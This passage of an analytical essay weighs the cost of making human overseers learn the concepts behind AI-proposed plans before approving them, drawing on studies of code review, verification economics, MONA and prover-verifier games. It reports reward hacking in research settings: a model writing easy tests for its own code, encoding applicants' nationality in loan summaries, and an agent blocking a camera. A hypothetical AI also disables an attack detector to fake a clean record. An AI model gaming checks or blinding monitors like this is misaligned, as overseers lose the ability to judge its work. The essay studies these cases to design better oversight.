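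He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were not disproportionately common after AI-written changes. A manager could reasonably ask what the missing reviews would have achieved. But the researchers note that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and how hard the code will be to maintain. Automated review may also have made up for some of the missing reviews. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

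A code reviewer usually knows the programming language and much of the codebase already, and has to decide only whether one change is right. An overseer facing a new concept has to learn how to judge whether a plan is right, which could take far longer than reading 61 lines of code. Busy reviewers can also skim or approve without comment. The test at the end of a lesson is there to prevent this, so the pressure that made reviews less thorough at this company would make the queue longer under teach-then-approve. But many plans would need no lesson, while nearly every code change is a candidate for review. The company's experience is therefore better evidence of what happens when people can't keep up with the work than of how far behind teaching would fall.

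### More code, few more releases

If a company doesn't send work around its slow steps, the work should pile up in front of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this buildup in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. This kept the comparison group from including people who were already using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

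With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers made 180 percent more commits, which are small bundles of code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but put out only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions packaged for others to use. Agents that work alongside the developer, considered alone, showed a similar drop-off. They increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

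Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort. How well one can make up for a shortage of the other is the *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean a fixed recipe, in which extra flour is useless without more eggs. For a single stage that gives equal weight to AI output *X* and human effort *H*, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

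output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the AI's output raises the total by 21 percent, and increasing it without limit raises the total by only 26 percent. The equal weights are this report's assumption, chosen for illustration, but the total has a ceiling under any weights when the elasticity is below one. If an overseer's understanding is one of the inputs, producing many more plans adds very little to the total.

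The study does not show that checking in particular holds releases back. Finished software also needs design decisions and testing, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use, perhaps because the additional apps were poor or because users had not yet found them. The data also exclude most enterprise software. Still, a company that adds a lesson to this process adds it where people are already the slow part, and Amdahl's law implies that the lesson will delay delivery by its full length.

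### Is the limit checking time or comprehension?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a general economic model around the same imbalance, with two costs for every task. The *cost to automate* is the cost of having an AI do the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The *cost to verify* is the cost of having a person establish that the AI did it properly. It equals the verifier's wage times the feedback delay (the time it takes to find out whether the work was good), divided by the verifier's experience. A picture is cheap to verify because anyone can judge it in seconds, and Catalini and colleagues think this is why image generators and chatbots were among the first AI products to catch on. A thirty-year investment plan is expensive to verify, even for an expert.

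The two costs divide tasks into four zones, according to whether each cost is low enough to be worth paying. In the zone that Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone, automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. A firm there can profit from deploying unchecked work, since it keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow, because computing gets cheaper while human time remains limited. They also expect experienced verifiers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work partly by doing the simpler parts of it, and firms are automating those parts. In the queue of plans, this would mean fewer overseers or longer lessons for each overseer.

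The paper is mainly theoretical, and the size of the problem depends on how fast the two costs actually change. The paper acknowledges that the cost to verify could fall too. Better tools for observing AI systems could shorten the feedback delay, and practice with AI tutors could build experience faster.

Their most relevant claim for teaching is that oversight is limited by the time people have to verify work, not by their ability to understand it. Someone who can judge one agent's work well can't judge the work of a hundred at once. This fits the software company, where reviewers presumably understood most of what they read but had three times as much to review. If time were also the limit for plans built on new concepts, teaching would address the wrong problem.

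But under teach-then-approve oversight, comprehension uses up the same hours. If an overseer has 30 hours a week, and checking a plan takes her one hour once she understands it, she can judge 30 familiar plans a week. If every plan also needs a 20-hour lesson, she can judge about 1.43. Her time is still the limit, as Catalini and colleagues say, but she spends nearly all of it on comprehension. Halving the checking time would therefore raise her throughput only to 1.46 plans a week, while halving the lesson would raise it to 2.7.

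The model does include learning. It divides human time among work that machines can measure, work they can't (including verification), formal education and practice. Education lays a foundation, and practice adds to a person's stock of experience, which makes each later hour of verification more productive. The formula for the cost to verify divides by this experience, and comprehension counts as part of it. When a plan depends on an idea that is new to the overseer, her relevant experience is close to zero and the cost becomes enormous. Teaching her the idea lowers that cost but takes time. The model treats learning as a long-term investment, but under teach-then-approve, the overseer may need a lesson before a particular plan can start.

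Whether an overseer spends more time checking plans or learning to understand them depends on how often a plan needs a lesson. If a check takes one hour and a lesson takes 20, she spends equal time on each when one plan in twenty needs a lesson. She can then judge 15 plans in a 30-hour week, half as many as if none needed one. If one plan in five needs a lesson, she can judge only six and spends four fifths of her time learning.

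## Can a concept taught once serve for later plans?

An overseer should need fewer lessons over time, because some later plans will rely on concepts she already knows. Once the grid engineer understands the interaction margin, she can judge the next plan that depends on it without another lesson. How much time this *reuse* saves depends on how often plans introduce concepts that are new to her.

Suppose that each plan takes *r* hours to review, that each new concept takes *t* hours to teach, and that the first *n* plans depend on *D*(*n*) distinct concepts between them. The total cost in hours is

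*n* × *r* + *t* × *D*(*n*)

Linguists have a formula for a similar quantity, the number of distinct words in a text. Doubling the length of a text does not double its vocabulary, because most of the words on a new page have already appeared. According to Heaps' law, the vocabulary grows roughly as

*D*(*n*) = *K* × *n*ᵇ

where *n* is the length of the text and *K* and *b* are constants. In English, *b* is typically about a half. Applying the law to concepts is an assumption with no data behind it, but it lets a single number, *b*, describe how well concepts carry over. *K* becomes the number of concepts in the first plan. If *b* is 1, every plan brings in as many new concepts as the first one did. If *b* is less than 1, new concepts get rarer but never stop arriving.

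Take two hours of review per plan, 20 hours of teaching per concept and three concepts in the first plan. The first plan then costs 62 hours, and the average changes as follows:

| Plans so far | Average hours per plan, *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 10 | 21 | 40 | 62 |
| 100 | 8 | 26 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 17 | 62 |

With *b* at 0.5, an overseer with 30 hours a week gets through 100 plans in about 27 weeks. With *b* at 1, she needs four years. Even at 0.8, the average falls to eight hours per plan only after 100,000 plans. The most important factor is whether new plans keep needing new concepts. Halving lessons to ten hours would still leave an average of 32 hours per plan when *b* is 1.

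Reuse also does little to speed up the first plans. With *b* at 0.5, the first ten plans take 210 of the 800 hours that the first hundred require. A company that adopts the rule is slowest in its first months, when a rival without the rule can pull ahead. It could avoid some of this delay by teaching the most widely used concepts before the first plan arrives, if it can guess what they are.

### Shared ideas, specialists and new words

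Plans in one field tend to share concepts. If the grid operator's AI next proposes adding batteries or connecting a solar farm, the interaction margin will probably matter again.

An organisation can reduce lesson time further by letting its overseers specialise. Suppose five overseers divide the 100 plans at random and *b* is 0.5. Each judges 20 plans, which depend on about 13 concepts, and spends about 268 hours in lessons. Many overseers need the same concepts, so the organisation teaches those concepts several times. If the plans instead fall into five fields that share no concepts, and each overseer takes one field, each learns six of the 30 concepts in 120 hours. But only one person can then judge each kind of plan, and a plan that spans two fields needs either two overseers or more lessons.

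Some evidence suggests that people's practice carries over to new cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1 percent to 82.7 percent in a later round with the same pool of people, who had more practice by then. But they were improving at a skill, and a new concept may not carry over in the same way.

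Whether a concept can be reused also depends on how broadly the teacher defines it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for ideas that only machines or only people have. They want each word to be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. The grid engineer might learn that "controllers can interfere with one another", which applies to nearly every later plan but would not help her predict the blackout at the industrial estate. A margin defined for one type of battery would let her predict it but might be useless for the next plan.

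*Neologism learning* is a method for adding a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts the new word's numbers while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) tested the method on a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery or one-sentence answers, they trained a new word on examples and then used the word to ask for answers of that kind. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples.

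The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant, then replaced each word with the model's description to see whether it had the same effect. The descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, but some were poor. One word, trained to make the model use "like" far more often, worked completely, but its description achieved only 32 percent of the effect. A model can evidently respond to a word correctly without being able to explain it well, which is a problem if overseers have to learn the concept from the model's explanation.

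Some explanations also mean one thing to a model and another to a person. When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym looks like a mistake. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. This is mildly encouraging for reuse because it suggests that a concept can carry over to another model, but an overseer who learned the concept under the name "lack" would have misunderstood it.

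The experiments show that people can use new words to control a model. They do not test whether people can learn a model's concepts from such words, and most of the words stood for concepts the researchers already understood. The word that came closest to a machine's own concept stood for answers that a stronger Gemini model scored as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained examples. Follow-up work has also focused on control. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses the words to steer models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word to stand for an unwanted trait, uses it as the model's instructions during further training, and removes it before deployment.

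Perhaps the best real example of reuse in alignment work is the data and code that let Leike's team cut its nine-month process to three months. Unlike stored data and code, though, a concept taught to an overseer is available only while she remembers it and stays in the job.

### Forgetting, new models and false familiarity

If the overseer forgets a fifth of her 30 concepts each year, and relearning takes as long as learning did, she needs 120 hours of lessons a year to retain all 30. That is four weeks of her lesson time, though people usually relearn faster than they learn. If she leaves, her replacement would need 600 hours, or 20 weeks, to learn all 30 concepts. The replacement could learn each one only when a plan requires it, but then plans that had become quick to approve would need lessons again.

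A new model may bring an entirely new set of concepts. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike calls his own calculation flawed for a related reason: at some point, the techniques used to align today's models will stop working on more capable ones. Speeding up the existing process would not then shorten the next one. Suppose *b* is 0.5, but a new model arrives after every 100 plans and shares no concepts with the previous one. The average time per plan stays at eight hours however many plans the overseers judge, instead of falling to four by the thousandth. Most new models would presumably keep some of the old concepts, so the average would fall somewhere in between.

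Heaps' law may also be too optimistic because an AI searching for the most profitable plan may well find it where nobody has looked, whereas writers don't choose words for being new. Once competitors have all adopted the good plans that people understand, further gains have to come from plans that people don't yet understand. So *b* could be low for routine plans but close to 1 for the most valuable ones. An overseer's average would then look good even though the most important plans were still delayed by the need to teach new concepts.

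Someone may also wrongly decide that an old concept is enough for a new plan. Suppose the grid operator's AI proposes connecting an offshore wind farm. The engineer sees that the interaction margin is wide and approves. But the margin she learned covers swings in frequency, and the wind farm's controllers can amplify swings in voltage. She would have been safer knowing nothing about interacting controllers, because then the rule would have required a lesson. Everyone involved also has an incentive to make this mistake, since skipping the lesson saves 20 hours. Boeing had a similar commercial incentive to argue that pilots' existing training was enough for the 737 MAX.

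One safeguard is to skip the lesson but keep the test. An honest AI that knows which concepts the engineer has learned could choose situations where those concepts give the wrong prediction, such as a voltage swing on a day with a wide margin. If each test takes an hour, the average time per plan over 100 plans rises from eight hours to nine, which is a small increase compared with repeating the lessons. The test also catches forgotten concepts. It would miss a gap that neither the AI nor the engineer recognised, but a full lesson might miss it too.

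### Teaching for a sample of plans

The organisation could also teach overseers the concepts behind a small sample of plans, have them judge those plans, and train an automatic judge on their verdicts to evaluate the rest.

Christiano has defended a version of this for training AI. Asked how a method with a resource-intensive overseer could compete, he replied that the overhead is acceptable if the overseer gives verdicts rarely enough. If a verdict takes ten times the resources of running the AI once, the AI should run more than ten times for every verdict it receives. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. An AI trained this way might still not be as good, because it might have to use much of its computing power to predict what the overseer would think, leaving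 less for finding good plans.

If *b* is 1 and overseers judge five plans in a hundred, the lessons and reviews take 310 hours instead of 6,200, an average of about three hours for each of the 100 plans. Sampling can therefore save time even when concepts never carry over. But the automatic judge is least reliable in that case, because if each plan depends on concepts that the others do not, verdicts on five of them are a poor guide to the other 95.

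Using sampled verdicts to approve plans is also riskier than using them to train an AI. A developer can discover a bad habit during training and correct it before deployment, but if the automatic judge wrongly approves the turbine plan, the industrial estate loses power. Strictly speaking, sampling breaks the teach-then-approve rule, since most plans start without anyone having learned what they depend on.

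Choosing which plans go to people should work better than picking them at random. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 of the Gemini sentences. Their AI rater searched the web and gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. The most common verdict was its answer, and the share of verdicts that agreed with it was its confidence. People then judged only the 280 sentences, about 15 percent, on which confidence was 62 percent or lower. The results were:

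| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence found by the AI | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences, where they got 71.3 percent right and the AI got 60.5 percent. The gain from routing is small, and it might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold for doing well on these same ones. Still, the combined system beat the AI while asking people about fewer than one case in six.

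The kind of help mattered too. Showing people search results and quotations improved their judgement, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. If that happened in the sampled lessons, the automatic judge would learn the AI's opinions, mislabelled as the overseers'.

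Routing saves less under teach-then-approve than it does in fact-checking. In the example with *b* at 0.5, 100 plans take 200 hours of review and 600 hours of lessons. If the automatic judge handles 85 familiar plans and sends people the 15 that contain all the new concepts, review drops to 30 hours but the lessons still take 600, so the total falls only from 800 hours to 630. If people instead judged 15 plans chosen at random, they would need about 12 concepts and spend 262 hours in all. The extra saving would come from leaving about 18 concepts untaught, with nobody checking the plans that depended on them.

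Routing also works only if the automatic judge can detect when a plan is unfamiliar. Confidence was a fairly reliable guide in the fact-checking study, where all the sentences came from the same source. On a plan unlike anything in the sample, 50 verdicts from one model could agree because the model makes the same mistake each time. An automatic judge trained on the grid engineer's earlier verdicts might have learned that she likes plans that save fuel and keep the frequency steady. It would then approve the turbine plan with confidence, because none of those verdicts showed her objecting to a blackout.

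Jain and colleagues argue that no amount of factual knowledge would entirely fix this. In their view, an AI may get good at predicting what people want in somewhat unfamiliar situations, but is unlikely to work it out in completely new ones without consulting them. If so, the plans that people most need to see are also the ones that require the most teaching.

### Only plans the overseers already understand

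At the extreme, the AI may propose only plans that its overseers already understand. This saves the time spent on teaching, but the plans perform worse. The grid operator's AI would look for the best plan an engineer can judge by the amount of spinning machinery, and the two turbines would keep burning fuel every night.

Whether this is cheaper than teaching depends on how much worse the best familiar plan is. If it saves 95 percent as much money as the new one, most companies would probably not bother with a four-day lesson. If it saves half as much, a rival that uses the new plan has a large advantage. Leike suggests that in a competitive market for AI models, even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch easily. An operator could also run the familiar plan while the engineer learns about the new one, so that the delay costs only the difference in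 savings between the two.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a similar limit into training. They are concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It is especially hard to catch when the trick takes several steps, each of which looks harmless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving aside any discount on later rewards, the AI learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

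*r*ᵢ + the expected total of all later rewards

The later rewards are what teach it to set up a trick now that pays off later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces them with an overseer's forecast *A*ᵢ of how useful the action will prove:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. She doesn't need to be able to invent the plan herself, because recognising a good move is usually easier than finding one.

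Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests it never saw.

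In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, so it scored lower than the ordinary model. The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The ordinary agent did this and the MONA agent did not.

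MONA also limits what an AI can learn. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have forecast its value. They considered the potential for harm from the systems of early 2025 limited, so they recommended more monitoring for those systems rather than MONA. They see MONA as preparation for much more capable AI, whose reward hacking people may no longer be able to detect.

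Unlike a rule about approving plans, MONA shapes what an AI learns and does not guarantee what the finished model will propose. But it suggests a way to move the lessons into training. The forecasts used in training can draw on slow and expensive methods, including whole research projects. Overseers could learn new concepts at that stage and approve actions that depend on them, and the finished AI could then use those actions without a lesson before each plan. Most of the teaching would happen once per model, during development. However, someone would still have to make the forecasts without using the actions' results. When the researchers replaced the forecasts with scores from letting another model finish the task, the AI went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

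### The price of being easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier OpenAI experiment on making an AI produce answers that a weaker judge can follow. The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were usually correct. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them.

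The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover earns a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, the prover learns to convince the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the helpful prover ends up producing only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them all while rejecting every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind could produce.

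Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people could check its work faster and more reliably. This suggests that practising on a small model can make an AI's work clearer to people, which is useful for oversight. The game seems to need the right difference in size between the two models. With a verifier a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable. With one as large as the prover, accuracy was high but people had trouble following the solutions.

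After training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to follow as before, and it was much more accurate. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. They thought their experiment might exaggerate this loss because the prover had to make its working readable while solving the problem. A second model could instead rewrite the solution afterwards.

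In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and never changes, while a second learns to translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check. The translations became easier to follow without reducing the system's accuracy, though measuring the improvement properly will require studies with people. If the result holds up, some of the performance lost by limiting an AI to understandable answers is avoidable. But this would help only when a plan can be justified in terms the overseer knows. The engineer would still need to know what an interaction margin is, even if a translator rewrote the case for the turbine plan many times.

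### Actions that work for reasons nobody knows

Christiano has pointed out that an action can reliably lead to good results even when it is very hard to discover why, and he finds it plausible that people depend on many such regularities to act intelligently. For example, doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without a settled account of how they work. An AI that could propose only actions with a known explanation would have to give up actions like this, while a competitor without this restriction could still use them.

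An overseer could accept such actions because of their results, and this might not break the rule of teach-then-approve oversight. The rule requires her to foresee the results and judge them, which she can do without fully understanding the mechanism. A doctor who knows the results of a thousand operations can predict that a patient will fall asleep and wake up again without knowing exactly how the anesthetic works.

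Christiano worries that, with this solution, the AI may know why an action only appears to work. An AI rewarded whenever a computer network seems safe from attack could disable the attack detector and build up a perfect record, as with the diamond and the camera. Honest teaching reduces this problem, provided the overseer knows to ask about the detector. A good record is better evidence when the AI can't influence how people measure the results, as when hospital staff can see for themselves that the patient has woken up.

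Refusing such actions until people understand them may not work either. Christiano suggests that by the time better methods let an overseer see why one action works, the AI will be capable enough to find others whose explanations she still can't follow. In the reuse model, this would keep *b* near 1 for the AI's best plans, no matter how many concepts the overseers had learned.

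## Which decisions could bear the cost?

Since some plans will always depend on new concepts, an organisation that can't afford to teach for all of them has to choose. Teaching pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *v* × *t*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the plan is harmful, *q* is the extra share of harmful plans that overseers catch because of the teaching, and *L* is the loss a harmful plan causes. On the right, *c* is the cost of the teaching itself, *v* is the value lost per day of delay, and *t* is the number of days.

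Suppose one plan in a hundred is harmful, each harmful plan that gets through costs $1 billion, and teaching lets overseers catch an extra 30 percent of them. Teaching then prevents an average loss of $3 million per plan. If the lesson costs $100,000 and takes ten days, it is worth the expense as long as each day of delay costs less than $290,000. The total cost is $2.1 million if a day's delay costs $200,000, and $10.1 million if it costs $1 million.

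Nobody has measured *q*. The chess study comes closest, but it tested whether grandmasters could find good moves, not whether they could catch bad ones. The exact value doesn't always matter. At $1 million a day, teaching would cost more than its $10 million benefit even if it caught every harmful plan. At $200,000 a day, teaching pays only if *q* is above 21 percent, so the decision depends on *q*.

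Researchers could estimate *q* by mixing harmful plans with harmless ones, then teaching half of the overseers about the plans and giving the other half a summary. If the summary readers caught 30 percent of the harmful plans and the taught overseers caught 60 percent, about 40 harmful plans per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The result might be too optimistic because the test's designers have to understand what is wrong with each harmful plan, while the plans that matter most may be harmful in ways that nobody has thought of.

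The rule also leaves out that teaching can keep good plans from being rejected, as well as stop bad ones. Without her lesson, the grid engineer would probably have rejected the turbine plan. If that plan saves $5 million a year, the savings alone could justify a four-day lesson.

Also, the company paying for the lesson may not bear the whole loss. If it had to pay only a tenth of the $1 billion, it would value the lesson at $300,000 and skip it even at a cost of $200,000 a day.

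Teaching a concept is easier to justify when several plans depend on it. If four plans do, and only the first has to wait for the lesson, teaching prevents an average loss of $12 million across the four. That is more than the $10 million cost of a ten-day delay at $1 million a day.

### When a plan can't be undone

An overseer who is unsure about a plan can wait, and waiting is worth more when the plan is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice of whether to develop a wild area. A developer who waits can still build later if the wilderness turns out to have little value, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on. So a developer who expects to learn more by waiting should be more reluctant to build than the average gain suggests, even if they care only about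 average outcomes. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

Suppose the grid operator's AI proposes demolishing the two turbines and selling the land. There is an 80 percent chance that this gains $10 million and a 20 percent chance that it loses $30 million because the grid turns out to need the turbines. Approving the demolition immediately would gain $2 million on average. Now suppose the engineer could find out which case she is in through a month of lessons and simulations costing $1 million. She would then approve the demolition only if it was going to succeed, and the average gain would rise to $7 million after paying for the lessons and simulations.

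Now suppose the operator shuts the turbines down but keeps them, and could restart them for $1 million if the grid needed them. Acting at once is worth $7.8 million on average, while waiting is still worth $7 million. The lesson no longer justifies the delay, because the operator can find out whether the grid needs the turbines by shutting them down.

This is why an overseer can approve a reversible plan with less understanding. In the decision rule, *L* shrinks to the damage done before someone notices the problem and reverses the plan, plus the effort and expense of reversing it. That loss can still be large. An operator can restore power to an industrial estate within minutes, but if the power stays off for several hours, the metal in an aluminium smelter's pots solidifies and repairs can take months.

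An engineer may also need the concept to notice the problem. If she had never heard of the interaction margin, she wouldn't know to check whether it was narrowing, and her first sign of trouble would be the grid starting to swing. The AI could teach her just what to watch and when to switch back, which should take much less time than teaching her to predict the whole plan. Or she could approve a week's trial with one turbine and take the full lesson while it runs. This still follows the rule because the trial is a smaller plan and requires less understanding.

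### Decisions that already take months or years

Governments are trying to speed up several decisions that now take long enough to absorb a five-day lesson, as these US examples show:

| Decision | Time taken | Newer target | Five days as a share of the newer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new drug | About 12 months for a standard review | One to two months for selected drugs | 8–17% |
| Licence to build and run a nuclear reactor | Nearly four years for the reactors Vogtle 3 and 4 | 18 months | 1% |
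| Environmental review of a large project | 4.5 years on average in 2010–2018 | Two years | 1% |
| The same review for some energy projects | As above | About 28 days | 18% |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its faster drug reviews in June 2025. President Trump ordered the 18-month limit for reactors in May 2025. Congress set the two-year limit for environmental reviews in 2023, and the Interior Department announced the 28-day version in April 2025. Europe has been more cautious. In 2023 the European Commission proposed cutting its medicines regulator's time for assessing a drug from 210 days to 180.

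Constitutional and treaty changes remain slow. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, was adopted in June 2023 and entered into force in January 2026. The states took about 100 days to ratify the quickest amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18. If an AI proposed such a change, the people voting on it would have plenty of time to learn what the proposal depended on, although teaching millions of voters is a much larger job than teaching one engineer.

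A long process makes teaching cheap only if the lessons take place while it is running, because *t* counts only the days that the lessons add. Suppose a new drug will bring its maker $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. If the overseer takes five days of lessons after everything else has finished, the delay costs nearly $14 million. With *p* and *q* as before, the lessons are worth their cost only if a harmful drug would cause a loss of more than about $4.6 billion. If she takes the lessons during the clinical trials, the only cost is the $100,000 for teaching, and the threshold falls to about $33 million.

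However, reviewers spend the months of an official review reading data and questioning the applicant, and a lesson would take time from that work. A shorter target for completing the review would leave less time for both, and researchers have linked drug approvals made just before review deadlines to more safety problems later. If governments shorten the process without adding reviewers, the decisions that now have the most time for a lesson could lose much of it.

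### Approving a policy in advance

Other decisions must be made in minutes or less. An intruder can spread through a computer network in minutes, trading programs react to one another in millionths of a second, and a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour. An overseer can't learn a new concept in that time. If she had to approve each action, the AI would act too late.

She can, however, learn the concepts behind a standing policy and approve it in advance. The policy sets out what the AI may do and under what conditions, and the AI applies it without asking each time. US stock exchanges already have simple policies like this. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes without anyone having to judge the crash while it is happening.

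OpenAI handles some security alerts in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated investigators examine suspicious activity by OpenAI's models and pass likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026, staff wouldn't need to make this decision in some cases. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

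Stopping trading or a training run is easy to understand and to undo, so an overseer has little to learn before approving a policy that allows it. A policy that lets an AI do something drastic requires her to learn much more, because she has to foresee what the AI will do in every situation the policy covers, whereas a single plan covers only one. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, after the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world. A person could have understood each criterion and still not realised that a friendly jet might meet them all.

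A policy approved in advance also can't cover an idea the AI has only just had. Suppose an AI defending a company's network invents a new way to trap an intruder during an attack. Under the rule, it has to fall back on something the overseer already understands, such as disconnecting the affected computers. After the attack, it can teach her the new method and ask her to add it to the policy. The company goes without the better defence once, which may be tolerable unless the attackers also have AI that invents new methods. In that case, the company could face a new method in every attack while limited to defences the overseer already understands.

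For missile warning, even a policy approved in advance might be unacceptable. Launching nuclear weapons is irreversible, so an automatic launch policy would give up the chance to decide later when that chance is most valuable. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. During a missile warning, an AI could help only with plans its overseers already understood, because they would have no time to learn about a new plan and good reason not to approve one in advance.

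### Starting or continuing a training run

A frontier training run, which produces one of the world's most capable models, has features of both groups. It lasts weeks or months, which leaves time for lessons, but a model that escapes its test environment can do damage within minutes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI treats them as a long-term aim and accepts that it will be hard to make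 them as rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

卜 describes the approval process. The documentation has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone outside the group that wrote the case then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. After the training team responds, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the developer should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

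This resembles teach-then-approve oversight in that the people with authority hear the argument and the case against it before they decide. But nobody tests whether they understood what they heard. A test would be fairly easy to add, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. The leaders could predict how the next copy would behave in a set of safety tests before seeing the results. If they were often wrong, they would know they didn't yet understand the training run well enough to approve continuing it.

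OpenAI now uses safety cases, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes as one of several new requirements that slow the release of its models. It gives no separate figure for the delay from safety cases. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers, and that stricter security for research had caused significant costs and delays by August. OpenAI has therefore accepted some delay for safety, but this doesn't show that it would accept the additional delay of teaching and testing its leaders.

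Outside checks could take longer still. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the claims are that training didn't give models an incentive to undermine their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If training had to stop for the whole four months, the delay would exceed the 100-day delay that loses the race in Kokotajlo's first scenario. But assessors inside the company can do much of the work while training continues.

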